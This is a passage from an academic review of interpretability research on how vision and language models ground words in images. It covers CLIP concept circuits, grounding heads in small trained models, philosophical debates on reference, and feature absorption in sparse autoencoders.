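These experiments support the claim that high-MassFlow features matter to the prediction, but they give less support to the more specific claim that the network reaches "angry" through concepts such as fire. This is because the disrupted paths mix features of all types, and perceptual ones carry most of the MassFlow. Adding noise to colour and edge features would presumably impair the recognition of a dog too. Disrupting only the object features, and comparing the effect on "angry" with the effect on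 an unrelated label, would test the role of the anchors more directly. Editing the icon would also be a more direct test. If erasing the flame lowered both the fire feature's activation and the score for "angry", and restoring that activation by hand brought the score back, this would be good evidence for each step from the flame to the fire feature to "angry".

### Caption statistics and visible cues

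A model could have learned to connect fire with anger because the two words often appear in the same captions. Ding and colleagues tested this on the captions of DataComp-1B, the dataset used to train their CLIP model. They measured association with normalised pointwise mutual information, which runs from −1 for words that never appear together to 1 for words that always do. For each abstract label, they checked whether the concrete concepts with the most MassFlow were also the most strongly associated with that label in the captions.

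| Labels | Icons per label | Mean rank correlation | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.066 | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.073 | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| 33 | 30 | 0.075 | 27.3% | 3.0% |

After correction for the number of tests, hardly any single label shows a reliable link. Before correction, however, between 14% and 27% of the tests passed, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance if there were no relation, so there may be a slight positive relation across the labels as a group.

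The researchers infer from these low correlations that metonymic grounding comes from the model's internal organisation and isn't simply a by-product of co-occurrence in the training data. The results don't support such a broad conclusion, because the test compares words with words, while CLIP learns by matching pictures with words. For example, among 1,000 training pictures with "angry" in the caption, 300 might show a red face while only five have captions that mention red. The words "red" and "angry" would then seem barely related, but CLIP would have had 300 opportunities to connect a red face with "angry".

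*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that caption writers systematically omit certain kinds of information, so public collections of captioned images lack it, and models trained on them do poorly on the corresponding kinds of reasoning. Caption writers may also omit colours and simple shapes, which carry most of the MassFlow, because few people would describe an angry face as round.

The two measures also differ in that normalised PMI adjusts for how common each word is, so a word that appears in all kinds of captions does not score highly just for appearing with "angry". MassFlow makes no such adjustment. If "red" and "circle" rank highly in the circuits for most labels, they will obscure any agreement between the captions and the more distinctive parts of a circuit.

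A better test of whether the concepts stay tied to the training data would count the visible cues in the training pictures. Researchers could use an image-labelling model to record whether each picture with "angry" in its caption shows a flame, a frown or a red face, then compare how often these cues appear in pictures with other captions. Until someone does this, the low correlations rule out only a simple dependence on which words share a caption.

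### Abstract nouns in photographs

Photographs of an abstract concept vary much more than icons do. In *Unveiling the mystery of visual attributes of concrete and abstract concepts*, Tater, Schulte im Walde and Frassinelli (2024) collected pictures for about 500 very abstract nouns and 500 very concrete ones. They used vectors from a vision transformer to find each picture's nearest neighbours, and counted how many belonged to the same noun. With 25 pictures per noun from Bing, 26.4% of the neighbours matched for concrete nouns and 2.8% for abstract ones. Random neighbours would match only about 0.1% of the time, so even the abstract nouns have some visual consistency.

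Part of that consistency may come from words written in the pictures, since Tater and colleagues found that pictures for concepts such as "intention" often just show the word. The gap between concrete and abstract nouns also depends on where the pictures come from. With 25 photographs per noun from Flickr, where users choose the tags, the transformer's figures were 6.7% for concrete nouns and 3.7% for abstract ones.

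Naber, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2025) reached a similar result in *Evaluating textual and visual semantic neighborhoods of abstract and concrete concepts*. Sets of pictures for abstract nouns had a weak but non-random structure in a vision transformer's vectors. When the researchers combined several pictures of each concept, its visual neighbours also matched its text neighbours more often than expected by chance. Ding and colleagues propose their circuits as an explanation for such findings, but describe the neighbourhoods as unstable.

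They also cite *AbsVis* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2025) for the claim that low-level image statistics can largely explain the apparent separation of abstract from concrete concepts. The relevant experiment seems to be in the 2024 study, and it supports a narrower claim. In that study, Tater and colleagues trained a classifier to tell abstract nouns from concrete ones using only how much the pictures of a noun differed from each other. They recorded the similarity of every pair of pictures in a table and summarised the table by its eigenvalues. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.9 give eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1, while two with a similarity of 0.1 give 1.1 and 0.9. The eigenvalues describe how varied the pictures are but not what they show.

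Similarities based on basic features such as colour and texture separated abstract nouns from concrete ones better than similarities based on the vision transformer. A model can therefore separate the two groups without recognising any of the nouns, and a model that does so may not represent "mercy" or "peace". The experiment doesn't show that the transformer's own vectors separate the groups because of colour and texture. The basic features did much worse than the transformer on the nearest-neighbour test, which depends more on what each picture shows. The basic features combined matched only 2.1% of neighbours for concrete nouns and 0.6% for abstract ones.

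The correct abstract label for a photograph is often unclear. For the 2025 dataset, Tater and colleagues showed people 675 photographs and asked each person for three abstract concepts that the picture conveyed. Five people saw each photograph, and only 10% of their answers matched another person's. For a photograph of a man in front of a painting, people suggested admiration and contemplation, while two vision-language models, which answer in text, suggested solitude and appreciation. When people rated how well a given concept fitted a picture, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answer is hard to tie to evidence for one concept if people don't agree on which concept the evidence supports. Icons mostly avoid this problem because their meanings are set by convention.

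Ghosh and colleagues studied pictures between these extremes. For each of 1,000 concepts, a language model chose associated objects and described a scene that included them without naming the concept. An image generator then drew the scene. The researchers kept concepts for which people agreed that the pictures suggested the idea without showing it. People and models chose the concept for each picture from four options. One picture for "age" contains an elderly man and an hourglass with a child in the sand, and the wrong options are "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability". People were right for 86.9% of the pictures, and the best of nine models was right for 65.9%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may well be smaller now. The test may also be harder for models than for people, because the researchers used CLIP to find wrong options whose pictures looked similar, and many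 models process images with an encoder like CLIP.

A conventional cue can also appear where the concept doesn't apply. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, a screenshot of a to-do list and asked it to select the most urgent task. With text alone, it chose to fix a security flaw in a login system. When they put a red alarm icon beside a routine code clean-up and less alarming icons beside the other tasks, it chose the clean-up. Its written reasoning described the security flaw as critical but still based the choice on the colour. This single constructed example doesn't show how often such mistakes occur.

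## How words become tied to what is in the context

CLIP connects pictures with words because its training rewards matching them. A language model's training rewards only predicting the next token, but after reading about a child holding a book, the model should expect the word "book" in the conversation that follows. In ordinary text, it can do this by copying, because "book" is the same token in the description and the conversation. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, removed this shortcut to see whether a model would still learn the connection, and which parts of the network would implement it.

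### Two tokens for every word

Wu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of speech with young children. The transcripts include notes on the scene, for example that a child takes a book from her mother. Every word has two tokens, one for scene notes (written here in capitals) and one for speech. BOOK and "book" start out no more related than BOOK and "duck", so the model has to learn the connection from the data.

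The test uses short contexts that the model never saw in training. In one, the scene note says that the child asked for a new BOOK, and the child's speech begins "I love this". The researchers recorded the model's surprisal at the next word being "book", which is −log P, where P is the probability the model gives it. Then they replaced BOOK with another scene token, such as TOY, and measured again. The grounding information gain is the difference:

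G = −log P(book | TOY) + log P(book | BOOK) = log [P(book | BOOK) / P(book | TOY)].

If "book" has a probability of 0.02 after BOOK and 0.005 after TOY, the surprisals are 3.91 and 5.30 with natural logarithms, and the gain is 1.39. The gain is zero if the scene token doesn't change the probability. The study averaged the gain over 100 common nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as mismatches. Because the two contexts differ in a single token, a positive gain shows that the prediction depends on that token. The model may still be unlikely to produce the right word, since probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.00005 would give the same gain.

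Transformers and Mamba-2 both developed a clear gain during training. Mamba-2 is a state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating an internal state instead of using attention. In both, surprisal after the matching scene token kept falling, while surprisal after a mismatched one soon levelled off at a high value. The LSTM, an older type of network that also updates a state one token at a time, showed almost no gain.

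Wu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to compressing everything it has read into its state, with no way to look up an earlier token by its content. Compression can't be the whole explanation, because Mamba-2 also compresses its input and didn't fail in the same way. The LSTM's four layers and lack of residual connections (the additions that carry a layer's input past it) don't explain the failure either, because a Mamba-2 model trained with the same restrictions didn't share it.

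### How much co-occurrence explains

A model might learn the link between BOOK and "book" simply because the two tokens often appear close together. To test this, Wu and colleagues counted, for each noun, the 512-token stretches of training data that contained both tokens. At many points in training, they calculated R², the proportion of the variation in gain between nouns that was explained by the logarithm of this count. R² rose sharply early in the training of the Transformers and Mamba-2, then fell while the gain continued to grow. In the LSTM, R² kept rising, although there was little gain to explain.

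Wu and colleagues conclude that the models first exploit co-occurrence and later rely on something richer. But R² measures whether frequent pairs have larger gains than rare ones, so it could also have fallen if the models learned every link purely by seeing the tokens together. Suppose BALL and "ball" share 5,000 stretches of text, and COMB and "comb" share 50. Early on, the gains might be 2.0 and 0.2, which the counts predict well. If the gains later reach 3.0 and 2.9, the counts no longer predict the small remaining difference, even if the model learned both links from co-occurrence alone.

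The link between a word's uppercase and lowercase tokens has to come from some statistic of the data, because the token numbers contain no information about it. The model could use indirect statistics as well as direct co-occurrence. For example, if BOOK tends to appear near READS, and "book" near "read", these patterns could help the model match BOOK with "book" even in a transcript where the two never appear together. To distinguish the two routes, one could remove every stretch of text that contains both COMB and "comb" and test whether the model still links them.

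### Gather heads and aggregate heads

Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, and each head has its own pattern of connections through which tokens draw information from other tokens. Wu and colleagues measured how much each connection mattered for a prediction by multiplying its attention weight by the sensitivity of the loss to that weight. In a 12-layer Transformer, the connections from the scene token to the position just before the target word became important during training, and were strongest in layers 7 to 9. They also trained a simple map to predict the next token from each layer's vectors. These predictions were poor in the early layers and began to improve markedly at layer 7.

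Two kinds of head, named in earlier work on how models retrieve information, seemed likely to be responsible. A gather head brings information from preceding tokens to the scene token. An aggregate head carries information from the scene token to the position where the model must predict the word. A head counted as either type if the corresponding connections made up at least 30% of its total importance. In one example, the scene note says a child painted a picture of a HORSE, and the child then says "my favorite animal is the". A single head in layer 7 carries information from HORSE to the last "the", which makes "horse" more likely.

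They then set the outputs of the aggregate heads to zero and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Training step | Aggregate heads per context | Surprisal with all heads | Without aggregate heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

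At step 20,000, removing the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85, which cuts the probability of the right word by more than half. Removing the gather heads lowered surprisal slightly, to 4.69, compared with 4.79 when random heads were removed. Wu and colleagues suggest that gathering matters little here because the contexts are so simple that the scene token is enough. Gather heads might matter more if the note mentioned two books and the child wanted the red one.

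The intervention is good evidence that the prediction depends on these heads, but the control could be stronger. The researchers chose the heads using the same contexts in which they removed them, which favours heads that happened to matter there. They could have used some nouns to choose the heads and others to test their removal. The table also gives surprisal rather than the gain. If removing the heads raised surprisal just as much after a mismatched scene token, the heads would be helping to predict nouns in general, not connecting BOOK with "book".

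### Replacing the scene notes with photographs

The next experiment used Visual Dialog, a dataset of photographs with questions and answers about them. DINOv2 turned each photograph into a set of vectors, one per patch, which replaced the scene tokens. Unlike CLIP's vectors, these hadn't already been matched to words. For the mismatched condition, an image generator repainted the part of the photograph that contained the object and left the rest unchanged, so the background alone can't explain a gain in the matched condition.

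The 12-layer Transformers again developed a steady gain, and R² again peaked early and declined. The effect was smaller than with scene notes, but larger when captions replaced the photographs, so the link seems to be harder to learn from visual features than from text.

For photographs, a head counted as an aggregate head if the share of its image-to-text connections coming from patches inside a box around the object met a threshold of 70% or 90%. With the 70% threshold, removing about 34 aggregate heads at step 300,000 raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while removing random heads raised it to 8.11. At step 20,000, removing aggregate heads had almost the same effect as removing random ones, with surprisals of 9.96 and 9.95, so the aggregate heads' specific role developed later. The number of aggregate heads explained only 18 to 25% of the variation in gain between nouns with photographs,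 compared with about 85% with scene notes in the first experiment.

The surprisal of 7.69 at the end of training still corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 2,200. The photograph makes the right word more likely, but these small models are far from naming objects reliably. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked at LLaVA-1.5-7B, a full-scale model that answers questions about images. They found many heads with the aggregate pattern but didn't test them by intervention. LLaVA's image vectors come from CLIP and already reflect language, and information about an object may be stored in image patches outside the object. Both make it harder to tell which heads link the object to its name.

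### Where image and word features meet

Identifying the heads that move information from an image to a word doesn't reveal what form that information takes. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to both a thing's appearance and its meaning in text. They trained a transcoder for each layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that accepts images and text, and built attribution graphs as others had done for text. Features that responded to both appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier features mostly responded to either images or text.

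Layer 20 of 34 is at nearly the same relative depth as layer 7 of 12, where the aggregate heads become important. This may be a coincidence, because the studies measured different things in models of very different sizes, but it fits an account in which a network first processes the image and then makes the result available for choosing words.

Yang, Xiong and colleagues tested one such path with a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". They switched off the middle-layer visual features for Mars and switched on those they had found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output then related to Earth instead. This supports a causal path from visual features to the planet's name, although they ran the experiment in a replacement model. A stronger test would use the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did for their antonym swaps. The Gemma study also covers only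 one model, and people grouped the features into circuits by hand.

A model can produce the wrong word even when a path of features connects the input to that word. For a picture of a hand with six fingers, general "hand" features strongly activated the features for "five", which outweighed those for the digit 6. The model had features capable of visual counting, but its answer reflected what is usually true of hands. In another case, a picture of Mars activated a visual feature for space shuttles, although the picture contained no shuttle.

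### Whether the words refer to anything

Wu and colleagues say their causal approach is in line with Harnad, who wanted words to be connected to things. They acknowledge that the scene-note experiment can also be seen as a study of symbol binding, which is how symbols become connected to one another. BOOK is connected to books only because a person watched a child and wrote a note. The octopus on the telegraph cable could learn the same link without ever encountering a book, if a second cable carried scene notes in a different code. A photograph of a book is more directly connected to the book, because light from the book determined some of the pixels. But the network connects a word with a photograph, and it is disputed whether this connects the word with books.

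Harnad's own demand is stricter. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, he puts the number of elementary names that he wanted to tie to the senses at about 1,000, because he and his colleagues found in an analysis of dictionaries that this many words were enough to define all the rest. He requires a speaker to be able to recognise and handle the things these words name, such as apples. Blind people learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them, which is a common objection to this requirement. Harnad replies that they understand the explanations because they have already connected enough other words with their own experience, whereas a language model has no such starting set. He would take the claim of meaning more seriously for a robot that could recognise and manipulate things on its own. A network that recognises books in photographs has some ability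 to recognise things but cannot manipulate them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that words can refer to things without direct contact with them. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because what they know reached them through a chain of other people. Text carries information about the world in the same way, and training a model on text adds the model to the chain. This meets the first of their two conditions, that an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents.

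Many things carry information without representing it. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. The second condition is therefore that the state must have the function of carrying the information, which it gets from a history of selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, so a heart that stops pumping is failing to perform its function. An internal state with the function of tracking a fact can fail in the same sense, and so can misrepresent that fact.

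Their main argument that language models meet this condition concerns the training that follows text prediction. Suppose people compare two answers, one saying that the Danube flows into the Black Sea and the other that it flows into the Adriatic, and prefer the first because it is true. Training makes such answers more likely and strengthens the internal states that help produce them. The model's success then depends on where the river flows, not only on which words usually follow "Danube". The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that this stage of training is too marginal to determine whether a model's words have meaning, since it isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive is a separate question from whether its words have meaning, because many simple organisms have internal states that represent things but do nothing impressive.

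Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes be enough. In their example, a Transformer called Othello-GPT learned to predict moves from records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it developed directions in its activations that represent whether each square is empty, "mine" or "yours". When researchers flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Training selected internal states that tracked the board because they helped predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this only in limited domains, because ordinary text rarely follows such strict rules.

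In their view, adding images doesn't settle whether a model's states refer to things. They doubt that CLIP's states do, because its training rewards only matching pictures with captions. A similar doubt applies to the models that Wu and colleagues trained. Training corrected those models only for predicting the wrong token, not for being wrong about the scene, so an aggregate head would be evidence of reference only if an argument like the one for Othello also applied to photographs.

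Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network that starts, by chance, with exactly the same weights as a trained language model. It would produce the same outputs, but on their account its states would refer to nothing, because no process selected them for carrying information. If they are right, probes and interventions can't establish a network's tie to the world unless we also know what training rewarded, because they would give the same results on both networks.

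Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, disputes this step of the argument. The theory of selected functions became credible by explaining animals. A frog whose visual system mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so the world itself does the selecting. In a language model, human raters do the selecting, and Cojocariu argues that the model's connection to the world is only borrowed from theirs. If most raters believed that the Danube flows into the Adriatic, training would reward the false answer, and the states it strengthened would track the raters' belief rather than the river's actual course.

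The objection seems to me strongest against training that relies entirely on raters' opinions.

 

This objection is weaker where success depends on what actually happens. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of actions. This training favours states that help bring about a particular result. Cojocariu would probably still object, because on his account organisms achieve grounding through experience, and language only coordinates with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly separate reference from consciousness and understanding. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what grounding requires of a model, and more experiments on attention heads would not resolve that.

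Another defence of the claim that models' words refer to things relies on the history of the words instead of the model's. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, because the name has a history of use that leads back to him. The text that models learn from has the same history. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not generally explain what it refers to. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by drawing on text that people have already given meaning.

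Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference from human language, but only in a derivative form. A word's history of use does not explain how a model selects the right referent in each context, since "Paris" has one history that leads to France and another that leads to Texas. Rhee argues that this selection depends on patterns of activation that training has shaped. Work on mechanisms can therefore show how a model uses context to choose between two things a word might refer to, but the claim that the word refers at all still depends on the people who used it before.

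If a model's internal states do refer to things in the world, they may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that because a model's training history is so unlike ours, it could track properties of the world that people have no word for. A feature that researchers label "book" might then represent something that only partly overlaps with books.

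## Whether sparse dictionaries recover a network's concept hierarchy

A feature labelled "book" can also fail to match books because of the method that found it. Much of the evidence on how networks form concepts comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, whose training favours using as few dictionary features as possible at a time. Every owl is a bird, so the "owl" and "bird" features should both be active on an input about an owl, but a dictionary can use one fewer feature by leaving one of them inactive.

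### Why one feature costs less than two

Suppose a network represents "bird" with the direction (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes owls from other birds with (0, 1). A sparrow then has the vector (1, 0) and an owl has (1, 1). This follows the geometry that Park and colleagues described, in which a refinement is at right angles to its parent concept. A faithful dictionary lists (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a merged dictionary lists (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its owl direction already contains the bird part. Both dictionaries reconstruct the sparrow and owl vectors exactly.

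| | Faithful dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations for a sparrow | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations for an owl | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Active features for an owl | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations for an owl | 2 | 1.41 |

The standard penalty on the sum of activations therefore favours the merged dictionary. The TopK design, which keeps only the k strongest features for each input, also favours it, because merging frees a place for another feature. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved this for both designs. If the bird part has strength a and the owl part has strength b, the separate features add a + b to the penalty and the merged one adds √(a² + b²), which is always less. This reduction is only possible if the "bird" feature is inactive for owls.

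Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed in *A is for Absorption* (2024) that training finds this solution. They built artificial vectors from four features, one active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features appeared independently, an SAE recovered all four. When the second feature appeared only together with the first, the SAE's latent for the first stopped activating whenever the second was present, and its direction for the second became the sum of the two features' directions. If 25% of inputs contain birds and 5% contain owls, merging lowers the average sum of activations from 0.30 to 0.27 with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Merging would fail if the owl feature sometimes appeared without the bird feature, because the merged direction would reconstruct those inputs wrongly.

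### Splitting and absorption

Chanin and colleagues distinguish two ways a general feature can break down. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. One SAE had separate features for tokens starting with uppercase L and lowercase l, but none for the letter in general. They consider this fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and a researcher may prefer to have them separate.

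In feature absorption, the general feature remains but is inactive on some of its own cases, because a more specific feature covers them instead. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google. One SAE feature seemed to represent "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short". A second feature, which responded to various spellings of "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main feature does when active.

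The researchers then checked whether the model used that contribution. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the word's first letter. Removing the feature had no significant effect if they first subtracted the probe's direction from it. The model therefore still represented "short" as starting with S, and the gap was in the dictionary's description of that representation.

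Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. No SAE feature matched the linear probes at identifying words' first letters. When an SAE allowed very few active features, its letter features were usually right when active but missed many words. Allowing many active features reduced the misses but made the letter features respond to more wrong words.

Larger dictionaries tend to make the problem worse, because they have more room for specific features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature responded to words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. They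 also describe a third distortion, feature composition, in which the dictionary has a feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle".

Absorption is easy to miss because the examples that activate a feature most don't include the cases where it fails to activate. Someone studying how the story model handles female names might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as one. Transcoders use similar penalties, so the graphs built from them may lack connections for the same reason.

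### When children collapse into their parent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a nearly opposite sense, for a dictionary in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. The general feature then replaces the specific ones, whereas in the "short" example the specific feature takes over from the general one.

Their theory predicts when a collapse saves more than it costs. Each child has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is the part specific to that child, and α is the size of that part. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If k children are active at once, the layer's vector is

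x = kv + α Σ rᵢ.

Let each active feature cost λ. Using one feature per child rebuilds the vector exactly and costs λk. Using only the parent costs λ for the single feature, plus a squared error of α²k for the missing details. The two are equal when

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three active children, the boundary is a penalty of 0.375 per feature. At a penalty of 0.3, using the children gives a lower total loss than using the parent alone (0.90 against 1.05). At a penalty of 0.5, the parent alone gives the lower loss (1.25 against 1.50). With only one active child, the parent alone always gives a higher loss than the child, because both options use one feature and only the parent leaves an error. Collapse is therefore a risk when several related concepts are active together, whereas the absorption that Chanin and colleagues described can occur when only one child, such as owl,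 is active.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α. The predicted boundary was always within 15% of the observed one, with a typical error of 2.6%, but they found the observed boundary by calculating the two costs for each sample, not by training an SAE, so the agreement mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs were close to the prediction in 12 of 16 combinations. The other four all had 16 children per family, and their dictionaries kept a parent direction alongside directions for the children's details.

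The test on real SAEs used families of nouns from WordNet and public dictionaries for Pythia-160m, a small language model. For each family, the gap is how closely the dictionary's directions match the family's overall direction, minus the average match for the individual children. The theory predicts a smaller gap in families with a higher estimated boundary. The table gives rank correlations after controlling for family size.

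| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| New families, with the measure fixed in advance | −0.605 | −0.914 |

There were 75 new families for layer 6 and 41 for layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the children produced an equally strong result. But the researchers had originally registered a different test, which measured how often the children in a family shared the same strongest feature. It gave a correlation of +0.41, while the theory required −0.6 or lower. The researchers traced the positive correlation mostly to family size and then developed the new measure, which defines the family direction differently in the two layers.

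Fixing the measure before testing new families protects against chance patterns in the first ones, but it does not rule out a common cause. The estimated boundary and the gap both depend on how the model's vectors for a family are arranged, so families whose members have similar vectors could have a low boundary and a large gap for reasons unrelated to the sparsity penalty. Varying the penalty while keeping the network fixed would be a more direct test.

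Adding a family's direction to the vectors in layer 6 made the parent category slightly more likely, and subtracting it made the parent less likely. Adding a child's direction raised the parent's likelihood just as much, so the experiment shows that this group of directions affects the parent's likelihood but doesn't separate parent from child.

### Dictionaries designed to keep parents active

The Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries inside one another. The smallest contains only the first features in the list, the next contains those and some more, and each has to rebuild the input by itself. The main part of the training objective adds up their errors:

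Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains "bird" but not "owl", and the input is the owl vector (1, 1). If the "bird" feature is silent, the smallest dictionary rebuilds nothing and has an error of 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Silencing "bird" for owls now has a cost that the ordinary SAE doesn't face.

On artificial data arranged in a tree, the Matryoshka SAE kept parent features active when their children appeared, while an ordinary SAE didn't. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption, less overlap between directions, and better results at reading and erasing individual concepts. Its results on such tasks usually held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often worsened. It was slightly less accurate at rebuilding the network's vectors.

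Keeping the parent active can make a dictionary more likely to lose a child. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the first feature matches the parent direction, adding a child's detail is worthwhile only when λ is below α². In the example with α = 0.5 and three active children, this lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25, so at λ = 0.3 an ordinary dictionary would use the children and a Matryoshka one would drop their details. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that training again, or at a different sparsity level, will find the same features, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

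Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary dictionary but add a penalty that compares inputs with each other. Take five birds, one of which is an owl. In the faithful dictionary, the "bird" activations are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and those for the owl detail are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. In the merged one, "bird" is active for only four birds, and "owl" has an activation of 1.41. The ordinary penalty adds the activations, which gives 6 for the faithful dictionary and 5.41 for the merged one. Treating each feature's activations across the five inputs as a vector and adding the lengths reverses the order:

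faithful: √5 + 1 = 3.24; merged: √4 + √2 = 3.41.

The method applies this second penalty to each feature and the feature closest to it in direction. It multiplies the penalty by the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the penalty is zero for unrelated features at right angles.

Jin and colleagues compared methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features in each dictionary. Their method had the least splitting and absorption of those that preserved reconstruction accuracy. The Matryoshka SAE had less of both but reconstructed the vectors less accurately. The two methods did about equally well on two tests that change a classifier's behaviour by removing selected features. The proof that the penalty discourages absorption assumes a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked. They also warn that the penalty could suppress distinct features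 that happen to have similar directions.

Neither method specifies which feature is the parent of which. Researchers usually call one feature the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples where this test identifies the wrong parent. A feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was weakly active on those words too. Another feature, active on 20% of all tokens, appeared to be the parent of many unrelated features.

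Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the cases in which the child is active, and require the parent's and child's directions to point the same way as the probe's. Their Tree SAE also builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by allowing a child to be active only when its assigned parent is. During training, it periodically moves inactive children to other parents.

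The researchers compared the Tree SAE with Matryoshka and other SAEs on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using about 24,000 features. A pair counted as a true parent and child if both directions were among the five most similar to the child's probe. The Tree SAE found substantially more such pairs, rebuilt the network's vectors more accurately than the Matryoshka SAE, and did about as well on absorption and splitting. But many of its features were never active, and some of its pairs still failed the second condition. The design requires a child's parent to be active, so we learn nothing about the network from seeing the two active together, and the comparison with the probe is better evidence.

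Some categories may be impossible to isolate with any dictionary of ordinary ReLU features. A layer might place birds along a line, with owls at position 3 and other birds at 1, 2, 4 and 5. A single feature is active on one side of a threshold, so it can't respond to owls alone. Two features can isolate owls if one is active above 2.5 and the other below 3.5, since only owls activate both. But no combination can isolate the birds that aren't owls, because any feature active at both 2 and 4 is also active at 3. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these limits. Its results concern what the best possible weights could do, and training may do worse.

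Another approach builds the hierarchy into the network. A concept embedding model predicts named concepts first and bases its final answer on them, so a person can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. Researchers introduced a hierarchical version in 2026, and *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extended it to several levels. The extended method needs labels only for the top concepts and uses an SAE to propose narrower ones. In pictures of kitchens, it found ingredients such as apples and variants such as red apples. Pictures that contained a concept scored higher than pictures that didn't about 80% of the time for ingredients and 79% for variants, but these averages exclude discovered concepts that matched no expected one. On a set of bird photographs, the model reached 73% accuracy, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Correcting the discovered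 concepts often improved the final answer, but sometimes had no effect or made it worse. These models make it easier to see which concepts an answer depends on, but they don't reveal the hierarchy in a network that wasn't built this way.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether easily described dictionary features are evidence of what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One version kept the trained token vectors, and another randomised those too. They also trained SAEs on the models as they were before training.

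A language model then described each SAE feature from examples that activated it. To score the description, it read texts with some tokens marked and judged which marks fitted the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones.

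A random network can score well because its input layer still gives the word "owl" the same vector every time. Later random layers transform this vector but don't necessarily erase it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for the token "owl", and "the word owl" describes it perfectly. The score doesn't measure whether the network represents owls and sparrows as birds.

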